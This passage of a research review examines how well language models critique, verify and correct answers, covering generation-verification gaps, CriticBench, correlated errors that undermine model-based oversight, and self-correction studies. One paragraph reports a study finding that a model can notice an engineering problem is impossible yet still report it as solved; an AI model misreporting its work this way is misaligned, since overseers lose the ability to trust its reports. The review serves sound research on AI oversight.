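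The team also tried choosing from more than two answers. The gains from discrimination seemed to rise slightly with model size, but the gains from critique did not. Using critiques to choose from eight answers may even have worked less well than using them to choose from four, though the results were noisy. These results are weaker evidence that critique improves with scale than the helpfulness ratings were.

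These comparisons have a further problem on tasks with right and wrong answers, because the gain from choosing between answers can rise or fall as the generator improves, even if the critic is perfect throughout. If a generator is right with probability *p*, a perfect critic choosing between two independent answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The gain over a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25 percentage points when *p* is 50% but only 9 points when *p* is 10% or 90%.

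### The gap and the relative gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to allow for this shrinking room for improvement. Their generation-verification gap is the rise in average quality when a critic's scores decide which answers to keep:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the generator, *g* is the critic, and *J* is the average quality of the answers. In mathematics, *J* is the share of correct answers. When a model checks its own work, *f* and *g* are the same model.

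The relative gap divides the improvement by the most that was possible. For one question with quality measured from 0 to 1, it is:

relative gap = (quality after filtering − quality before filtering) / (1 − quality before filtering)

If filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/50, or 20%. If it raises accuracy from 90% to 94%, the gap is only 4 points but the relative gap is 4/10, or 40%. The critic adds fewer points to the better generator's accuracy but cuts its error rate by a larger fraction.

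Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for a whole test by averaging the relative gaps of its questions, which can give a very different result from using the ratio of the overall averages. Suppose filtering raises accuracy on one question from 90% to 100% and leaves another at 10%. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, so the relative gap based on the overall averages is 10%. But the two questions have relative gaps of 100% and 0%, which average to 50%. Questions that the generator nearly always gets right can therefore have a large effect on the result.

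*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for a different measure: how far the answers a verifier selects fall short of those a perfect selector would choose from the same samples. A better verifier makes this gap smaller but Song's gap larger.

### How the gaps change with training compute

Song and colleagues measured both gaps in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 1,320 grade-school problems and 5,000 harder competition problems. They chose *base models*, which have not been fine-tuned after pre-training, so that differences in later training would not affect the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

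The model judges answers in several ways. In the multiple-choice method, the score is the probability the model assigns to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the reasoning methods, the model writes a short justification and then gives either a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, it compares answers in pairs until one is left.

The relative gap rose with pre-training compute for some methods, particularly the 1-to-10 score. The researchers suggest that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a different rate in each model family. The absolute gap had no such general trend. The table shows the Qwen1.5 family's results on the grade-school problems, keeping only answers the model scored 8 or above.

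| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap rises overall but dips at 7B, so the researchers slightly overstate the trend when they call it monotonic. The absolute gap hardly changes between 4B and 32B, but in the Llama-2 family, under the same rule, it rises from 0.3 points at 7B to 3.4 points at 70B.

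The choice of method made a large difference. With the multiple-choice method, keeping the best-scoring 20% of answers to each question raised the 7B Qwen1.5 model's accuracy by 7.4 points but lowered the 14B model's by 5.6 points. Judgements with written reasons were more stable and consistently helped the medium-sized and large models.

The trend was less predictable in fine-tuned models. The Qwen1.5 chat models and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models did not show it. The Llama-2 chat models did, but there were only three of them. The clearest evidence of scaling therefore comes from base models, which people rarely use as critics.

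### What a rising relative gap means

The relative gap (the accuracy gain divided by the generator's error rate) can rise even if critique is not improving faster than problem solving. For example, a critic might always flag half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, discarding the flagged answers leaves 27 right and 35 wrong out of every 100. Accuracy rises to 43.5%, a relative gap of 19%. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the same critic leaves 81 right and 5 wrong. Accuracy rises to 94.2%, a relative gap of 42%.

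A critic whose recall stays the same as errors get harder has become more skilled, since it has kept up with the generator. But the relative gap can grow considerably when critique only keeps pace.

Another measure is the number of right answers that remain for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies this ratio by (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − recall), which is 1.8 for the critic above, whatever the generator's accuracy. Using the overall averages in the table, the multiple is 1.00 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model, 1.04 at 1.8B, between 1.08 and 1.09 from 4B to 32B, and 1.14 at 72B. These figures are rough because they ignore differences between questions, but they suggest that the smallest model could not usefully check its own answers, that the middle-sized models' checking roughly kept pace with their improving answers, and that the largest model did somewhat better.

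### Crossing critics with generators

When a model checks its own answers, changing its size changes both the generator and the critic. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues had every model in the Llama-2 and Qwen2 families check the answers of the others in its family. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew as the critic's pre-training compute increased and shrank as the generator's increased.

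The researchers attribute the shrinking gap to the subtler errors that stronger generators make. Some of the shrinkage must also come from stronger generators having less room to improve, because this experiment used the absolute gap. The hypothetical critic above adds 13.5 points to the weaker generator's accuracy and 4.2 to the stronger one's, even though the errors are equally hard to find. A small critic needed less compute to run, but it did not always improve a larger generator's answers.

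Song and colleagues also tested whether Qwen1.5 models from 7B to 72B could keep improving over repeated rounds of training on answers they had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, perhaps because it had settled on answers it could not recognise as wrong.

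Combining methods of judgement helped slightly. For the 72B Qwen2 model, keeping only answers that passed all three methods raised accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. Models also scored their own answers generously. Among the models whose scores the team plotted, the most common score was 10 out of 10.

### Facts and sudoku

The advantage of checking largely disappeared on factual questions. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2 models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real searches. Accuracy rose from 6.5% at 0.5B to 41.5% at 72B, but filtering changed it by less than one percentage point at every size. They suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, and that checking adds no new information. Davidson and colleagues later found a stage at which models can verify a fact but not recall it, so the result may depend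 on which facts a test includes. It may also depend on the method, because the published results for these questions use only multiple-choice judgements, which were unreliable in mathematics.

Most models gained nothing from checking and filtering Sudoku answers, although Sudoku ought to favour checking. The test used 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen2 7B solved 2.1% of them with or without filtering. Filtering raised Qwen2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, a far larger gain than it made in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2%. Size alone was not enough, since the 70B Llama-2 and Llama 3 models gained nothing.

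Song and colleagues suggest that checking a sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that models have probably seen many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku. A task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Once the model can check its attempts, the benefit may be large because so many of them are wrong.

### Solving, critique and correction across 17 models

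*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compared the three skills across a wider range of questions. Its 15 datasets cover mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Eight models wrote the roughly 3,800 answers, and 17 models then judged them. All but two of these 17, which had been specially trained as critics, also tried to solve the original questions and correct the answers.

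The table shows results for prompts that included a few worked examples. The critique score is the standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall for wrong answers.

| Model | Questions solved | Critique F1 | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.7% | 41.3 | 42.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.4% | 32.5 | 45.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.5% | 52.5 | 46.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 45.2% | 25.8 | 45.4% |
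| Mistral-7B | 47.4% | 55.7 | 42.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7% | 59.9 | 51.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.3% | 86.0 | 70.0% |
| Guessing, or leaving answers unchanged | – | 50.8 | 48.4% |

Lin and colleagues report that critique and problem solving improve at nearly the same rate. Their averages for the 15 models without special critic training broadly support this. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.80, and a model that solves one percentage point more of the questions scores, on average, about 0.9 points higher on critique F1. GPT-4 strongly affects these figures, and without it the correlation drops to about 0.67 and the difference in F1 to about 0.7 points.

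The slope is also hard to interpret because accuracy and F1 are different measures. A critic that flags very few answers can have a much lower F1 than guessing would. With a prompt that asked for analysis but gave no examples, the 13B version of Vicuna, a chatbot based on Llama, flagged only 4.8% of answers when 51.6% were wrong. Some of the improvement in F1 may therefore come from models flagging more answers.

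Correction improved more slowly than problem solving. For each additional percentage point of questions a model solved, accuracy after correction was only about half a point higher. Most models made the set of answers worse overall. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two versions of Mixtral-8×7B improved it, and only GPT-4 did so by much. When Lin's team told the models which answers were wrong, so they could leave the right ones alone, every model improved on the original answers.

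Whether models were better at critique or at solving also depended on the task. They generally scored higher on critique in mathematics and code, but higher on solving in the algorithmic tasks, which require attention to small details. So models did not find checking easier than solving on some tasks that look easy to check, such as counting.

Lin and colleagues also compared solving, judging and correcting question by question. Larger models more often succeeded at all three on the same question. Still, every model correctly judged some answers to questions it could not solve and misjudged some answers to questions it could. A model can judge correctly by luck, since about half the answers were wrong, but the misjudgments on questions it could solve suggest that models do not always apply their problem-solving ability when they judge answers.

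### Does a critique score tell us anything extra?

If critique simply follows problem-solving ability, a test of critics adds little to an ordinary test of problem solving. *S2J* (2025) found evidence that it does in part. Among models that write out their judgements, those with similar problem-solving ability judged answers about equally well. All the models performed similarly when the prompt included the right answers, so much of the difference between these critics came from how well they could solve the problems. Even so, they often misjudged answers to problems they could solve.

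The same link appears within a single model. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested two models on two sets of mathematics problems. Both were much better at finding the first wrong step in a solution when they had solved the problem correctly. Errors may also be easier to find in easy problems, so this result does not establish that solving a problem helps a model find them.

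*Variation in Verification* adds that verification accuracy is most closely linked to problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, where it rises almost linearly with that ability. On hard problems, verification accuracy levels off while models still lack the ability to handle them. On easy problems, other skills matter more, and a model may solve a problem correctly yet miss a subtle error in another model's solution. A single correlation across all problems would hide these differences.

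Training can also change one skill more than the other. The two specially trained critics in *CriticBench* had only 13 billion parameters, yet they scored 65.3 and 61.1 on critique, above GPT-3.5. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions when trained to do so, and that the skill carried over to solutions from other models. The training also affected problem solving, which then took far fewer tokens.

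*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested newer models on solvable engineering problems and on flawed versions with no valid solution, counting how often the models rejected the flawed ones. Models that solved more problems also tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But two models with similar problem-solving results could differ greatly in how often they rejected flawed problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

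The study found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved, so a low rejection count does not necessarily mean that the model missed the flaws. The discriminators of 2022 similarly outperformed written critiques. The newer evidence is also preliminary. Claude Opus 5 at first rejected more flawed problems than Opus 4.8, but a second round of data collection did not reproduce the difference. The researchers tested each model at only one reasoning setting and could not rule out that the companies had changed the models between the two rounds.

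## Do errors get harder to find as the models that make them improve?

A critic can improve on a fixed test and still catch a smaller share of errors in use, because generators also improve and a larger share of their errors may be subtle. Suppose an old critic catches 60% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and a new critic catches 90% and 30%. If the test consists of the old generator's errors, and 80% of those are obvious, the old critic catches 50% of all the errors in the test and the new critic catches 78%. But if only 20% of the new generator's errors are obvious, the new critic catches 42% of that generator's errors, a smaller share than the old critic caught of the old generator's.

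The number of missed errors may still fall. If the old generator gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong, the old critic misses about 20 errors and the new critic about 6. The number falls because the generator makes fewer errors, even though the critic catches a smaller fraction of them (about 40%, down from about half).

Real critics show a similar pattern. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, which contains solutions by older models, but 2.5 on the same task in Hard2Verify, for which Pandit and colleagues used solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Hard2Verify also has harder problems and stricter labels, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the newer models. The harder-to-criticise summaries that Saunders and colleagues found and the shrinking gap that Song and colleagues found also suggest that errors get harder to find as models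 improve, but the causes are similarly uncertain.

### Fifteen models checking one another

*Variation in Verification* separates the difficulty of the problem from the strengths of the generator and the critic. The researchers used GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model served as both generator and critic. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language.

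Each model answered each question 64 times. The researchers used the share it got right as a measure of its ability, and the average share across all fifteen models as a measure of how easy the question was. For each question, the critics then judged eight answers from each generator, half of them wrong where possible. They wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers scored verdicts on right and wrong answers separately and found that the two scores depended on different factors.

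### Hard problems and rejected right answers

Critics accepted more of the right answers as problems became easier, in every model family. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The likely reason is that critics tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag share a colour. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. The researchers had another model review GPT-4o's judgements, and it found that GPT-4o had made mistakes in solving the problem in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems.

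This habit can push a critic below chance. If a critic always answers three-option questions wrong, it will reject every right answer and accept the wrong answers that match its own, which are about half of them. Its accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Critics did fall below 50% on the hard language-reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

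Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before judging also accepted more right answers on easier problems. Unlike the standard models, they also caught more of the errors on those problems.

### Strong generators and less visible errors

Critics caught far fewer errors when the generator was stronger, though its strength had little effect on whether they accepted right answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every critic. It also held for the two reasoning models, for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and with two other prompts.

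One problem shows how this happens. Two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The answer is 13/18, since the sum is even if both pick an odd prime or both pick 2. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and gave the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, and its otherwise correct calculation gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B approved this solution and repeated the mistaken claim that both numbers must be odd, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's answer.

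The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical slips and missing final answers to see whether this was typical. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers contained such errors.

GPT-4o's mistake was an omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that every tested model had more trouble detecting omissions than contradictions or invented facts, as did people. Noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there, which the text itself doesn't show. Pandit and colleagues describe similar cases in olympiad proofs. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved a proof step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result after showing it for a single input, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis.

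### When a small critic matches a large one

Being better at solving problems helped critics most reliably on problems of medium difficulty. On problems that the fifteen models solved 40–50% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and scored 75% as a critic, averaged over right and wrong answers, while a model that solved about half scored 70%. On harder problems, which the fifteen models solved 20–30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored around 70% as critics. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their scores as critics differed by about 10 points.

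The researchers also used critics to filter answers and measured how much this raised accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o mainly on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong, but neither critic helped much in these cases. With a strong generator, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. On language-reasoning questions, both critics caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, though Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

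Filtering helped most when the generator was weak or of medium strength. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma-2-27B before GPT-4o filtered their answers and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards.

### Are only the hard problems left?

The falling catch rate could be a selection effect. Strong generators solve the easy problems, so their remaining errors come mostly from hard ones. Suppose a critic catches 80% of errors on easy problems and 30% on hard ones. A weak generator makes 70 errors on easy problems and 30 on hard ones, and the critic catches 65% of them. A stronger generator makes only 10 errors on easy problems but still makes 30 on hard ones, and the critic catches 17 of the 40, or about 43%. The catch rate falls even though the stronger generator's errors are no harder to catch than the weaker one's on problems of the same difficulty.

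*Variation in Verification* controls for this. When comparing generators, it kept only problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, it randomly chose one wrong answer per generator, then averaged the results over eight such selections. The drop from 68% to 17% comes from this matched comparison, so a different mix of problems can't explain it. The catch rate depended consistently on difficulty for the two reasoning critics but not for standard critics, which makes matching more important in tests of newer models.

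Hard2Verify lacks this control. All three critics found it easiest to catch the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. But Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 flawless solutions out of 72, so its errors cover almost every problem, while the stronger models' errors probably come from harder problems on average. The difficulty of catching errors also doesn't follow the generators' strength exactly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch even though GPT-5 wrote more flawless solutions.

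Matching problems does not remove another selection effect, which comes from wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong for 2% of problems, a strong generator may answer those problems correctly and still be marked wrong, and a critic that approves its answer appears to have missed an error. Such cases make up at most 5% of the supposed errors of a generator marked wrong on 40% of problems, but could make up 40% for a generator marked wrong on only 5%. The matched comparison may even contain a higher share of these problems, since a strong generator appears to fail them every time. The true drop is therefore probably smaller than the measured drop from 68% to 17%. Hard2Verify is less affected by wrong keys because experts labelled every step, and it also found that the weakest generator's errors were the easiest to catch.

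### Two critics with the same blind spots

If one critic misses too many errors, a user might add another. Suppose each of two critics misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, that share is 20%, and the second critic adds nothing. In general, the share missed by both is 4% + ρ × 16%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At the correlation of 0.39 from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it would be about 10%.

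Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models' errors are on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and one with 71. Accurate models agree on many right answers even if they have nothing else in common, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On average, they did so 42.3% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller, compared with 12.7% and 33.3% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options.

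Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, the team's regression implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time if their accuracy is average, and about 74% if it is one standard deviation above average. A critic that solves the problem and compares answers misses these shared errors, because the wrong answer matches its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this method overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

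Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy differently. Their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree. For accuracies *a* and *b* and *k* options per question, it is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1). For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. Two models with 50% accuracy would agree 33.3% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a similarity of 0.70.

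The team divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. In a separate experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlations between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

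### Shared difficulty or shared weaknesses?

Neither measure accounts for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two unrelated critics each miss 5% of one half of the errors and 35% of the other half, so each misses 20% overall. If all the errors were equally hard, 4% would be missed by both critics. The actual share is 6.25%, because the same errors are hard for both.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. When they accounted for both, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

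That does not settle the question, because the method infers difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated, but a correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of hidden factors such as difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement.

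A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models avoids this circularity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the difficulty of each item by how much 100 people disagreed about it, in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had voted independently. Human-rated difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% when the researchers graded difficulty more finely. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent votes would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of those shared mistakes, the models wrongly called two sentences contradictory, which looks like a common bias. However, the items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

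Wrong answer keys could also make errors look shared, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates, where the errors of 15 small models had a correlation of about 0.65 when extreme items carried less weight. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

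Adding a second critic doesn't help with errors that both critics miss, whether they miss them because the errors are hard or because the critics were trained similarly. The cause does affect the remedy, since a differently trained critic of the same strength can help only if the misses come from training.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

The overlap is greatest when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds that a critic accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A critic that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept between 50% and 79% of its own. This can happen even if the critic doesn't recognise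 its own writing, because it may know the answers to some of the questions other models got wrong, but it has already got the questions behind its own errors wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* examines the most persistent of these errors. The researchers compared a model's most probable answer to a question with 15 randomly sampled answers, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 had the same wrong meaning. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so these made up a larger share of the total.

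They were also harder to detect. The table shows how often each method gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one when Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring disagreement between samples | 88% | 46% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 76% | 63% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 92% | 79% |
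| The same probe combined with one of a second model | 94% | 87% |

Repeated sampling doesn't help find self-consistent errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. A second model helps because it often doesn't make the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

This low overlap may still be consistent with the high agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of a set that also includes questions the larger model answered correctly. If the larger model got two thirds of that set right, the overlap on the rest would be nearly 30%. The questions here were also open-ended, so there were many more possible wrong answers than in a multiple-choice test.

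The second model's size mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, increasing the second model's size from 3 billion to about 70 billion parameters raised the combined detection score by a little over 3 points, while using a Llama model instead of a Qwen model of similar size raised it by about 1 point.

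## Do larger models correct themselves more successfully?

In self-correction, a model checks its own answers, with no second model to catch the errors it repeats every time. It must find and fix its wrong answers without changing its right ones. Larger models start with more right answers, so there are more that a bad revision can make wrong.

### When does revision raise accuracy?

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before revision. The *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right. The *damage rate*, *f*, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Revision then changes accuracy by:

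change = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *f*

Suppose two models each repair 20% of their wrong answers and damage 10% of their right ones. The first starts with 60 right answers out of 100, so it repairs 8 and damages 6, for a net gain of 2 points. The second starts with 90 right answers, so it repairs 2 and damages 9, for a net loss of 7.

Revision breaks even when *f* = *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*. With a repair rate of 20%, the limits are:

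| Accuracy before revision | Highest damage rate without a loss |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

Even if a model with 99% accuracy fixed every error, revision would lower its accuracy if it also changed more than about 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. A model can therefore get better at both fixing errors and keeping right answers, yet gain less from revision than a weaker model does.

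*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) extends the rule to models that revise only the answers they flag as possibly wrong. The repair rate is then the share of wrong answers the model flags (its recall) multiplied by the share of those it fixes. The damage rate is the share of right answers it flags (its false-alarm rate) multiplied by the share of those it changes to wrong ones. A false alarm does no harm if the model works through the problem again and reaches the same answer.

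Small damage rates matter most in long tasks. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Suppose an agent's tasks each take 100 steps, it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task fails if any step is left wrong. Without review, the agent completes 37% of its tasks. If it reviews every step, with a repair rate of 50% and a damage rate of 1%, it completes 22%. With a damage rate of 0.1%, it completes 55%. This calculation treats the steps as independent. It also leaves out the outside information, such as error messages, that real agents often get and that makes mistakes easier to notice.

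### Early attempts without outside information

The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds, without telling it whether it was right.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
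| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case. The two GPT-4 models kept their first answers more often than the weaker models did and usually lost less accuracy, but on mathematics GPT-4 lost more than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right at first, which left only 9 to correct. Its net loss of 13 right answers means that it changed at least 13 of the 191, or 6.8%, to wrong ones.

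Huang's team tried three wordings of the review request on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised accuracy. The wording did affect how much accuracy fell. After a single round, one request lowered Llama-2's mathematics score to 43.5%, while another lowered it only to 58.0%.

Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revising once the answer was right, which sets the damage rate to zero. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, a repair rate of 57%. But the questions have five options, so picking at random among the untried options would already repair 50% of errors in two rounds.

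A poor first prompt can also make revision look useful. An earlier study reported that revision raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its review prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt. When Huang's team put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after it. Revision also uses extra computing, which a developer could use to generate more answers instead. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers scored 83.0% on grade-school mathematics after nine responses, while a vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

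These results concern questions with a single right answer. In the 2022 OpenAI study, the larger models improved their own summaries by revising them, but a summary can get better by degrees, and the models could keep the original if they rated it higher.

### Finding the error or fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step answers that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each. The errors were easy for people to see, as labellers with no special training agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks that people labelled.

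GPT-4 was the best at finding errors. When it judged each step in turn, it identified the step containing the error, or correctly reported that there was none, 52.9% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 14.8% of the time. OpenAI has not published either model's size.

To test correction, the researchers told PaLM 2 where its first error was. The model had up to eight tries to rewrite that step differently, and then continued from there. For comparison, they also had it restart from a randomly chosen step.

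| Task | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Damaged, true location | Damaged, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Completing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

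The model repaired 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers when it was given the location of the error. Still, on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so the title's claim that models "can correct" errors is somewhat overstated. The correction method was deliberately simple, and a better one might repair more. The experiment tested correction with only one model, so it can't show whether larger models are better at fixing an error once its location is known.

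Even when PaLM 2 was given the true location of the error, revision made some right answers wrong, because the model had reached them through a faulty step. Tyen and colleagues apply the break-even rule to the shuffled-objects task. At these rates, revision would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower a 99% accurate model to 92.8%. The second figure is probably too low, since a model that accurate would presumably reach fewer right answers through faulty steps. The damage rates are also imprecise, because most tasks had only 45 right answers.

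The team then simulated critics that located the error correctly only some of the time. On most tasks, corrections fixed more answers than they spoiled once the critic was right about 60–70% of the time, more often than GPT-4 was. A much smaller PaLM 2 model, trained on errors from the other four tasks, beat the prompted Unicorn model on four of the five tasks, but it was also less accurate than that. Locating errors remained hard in later work. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) reports failures even when the model could read a correct solution.

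### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train self-correction directly. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, answered each competition mathematics problem, received a general instruction to correct any error, and answered again. The last two columns of the table below show shares of all problems.

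| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
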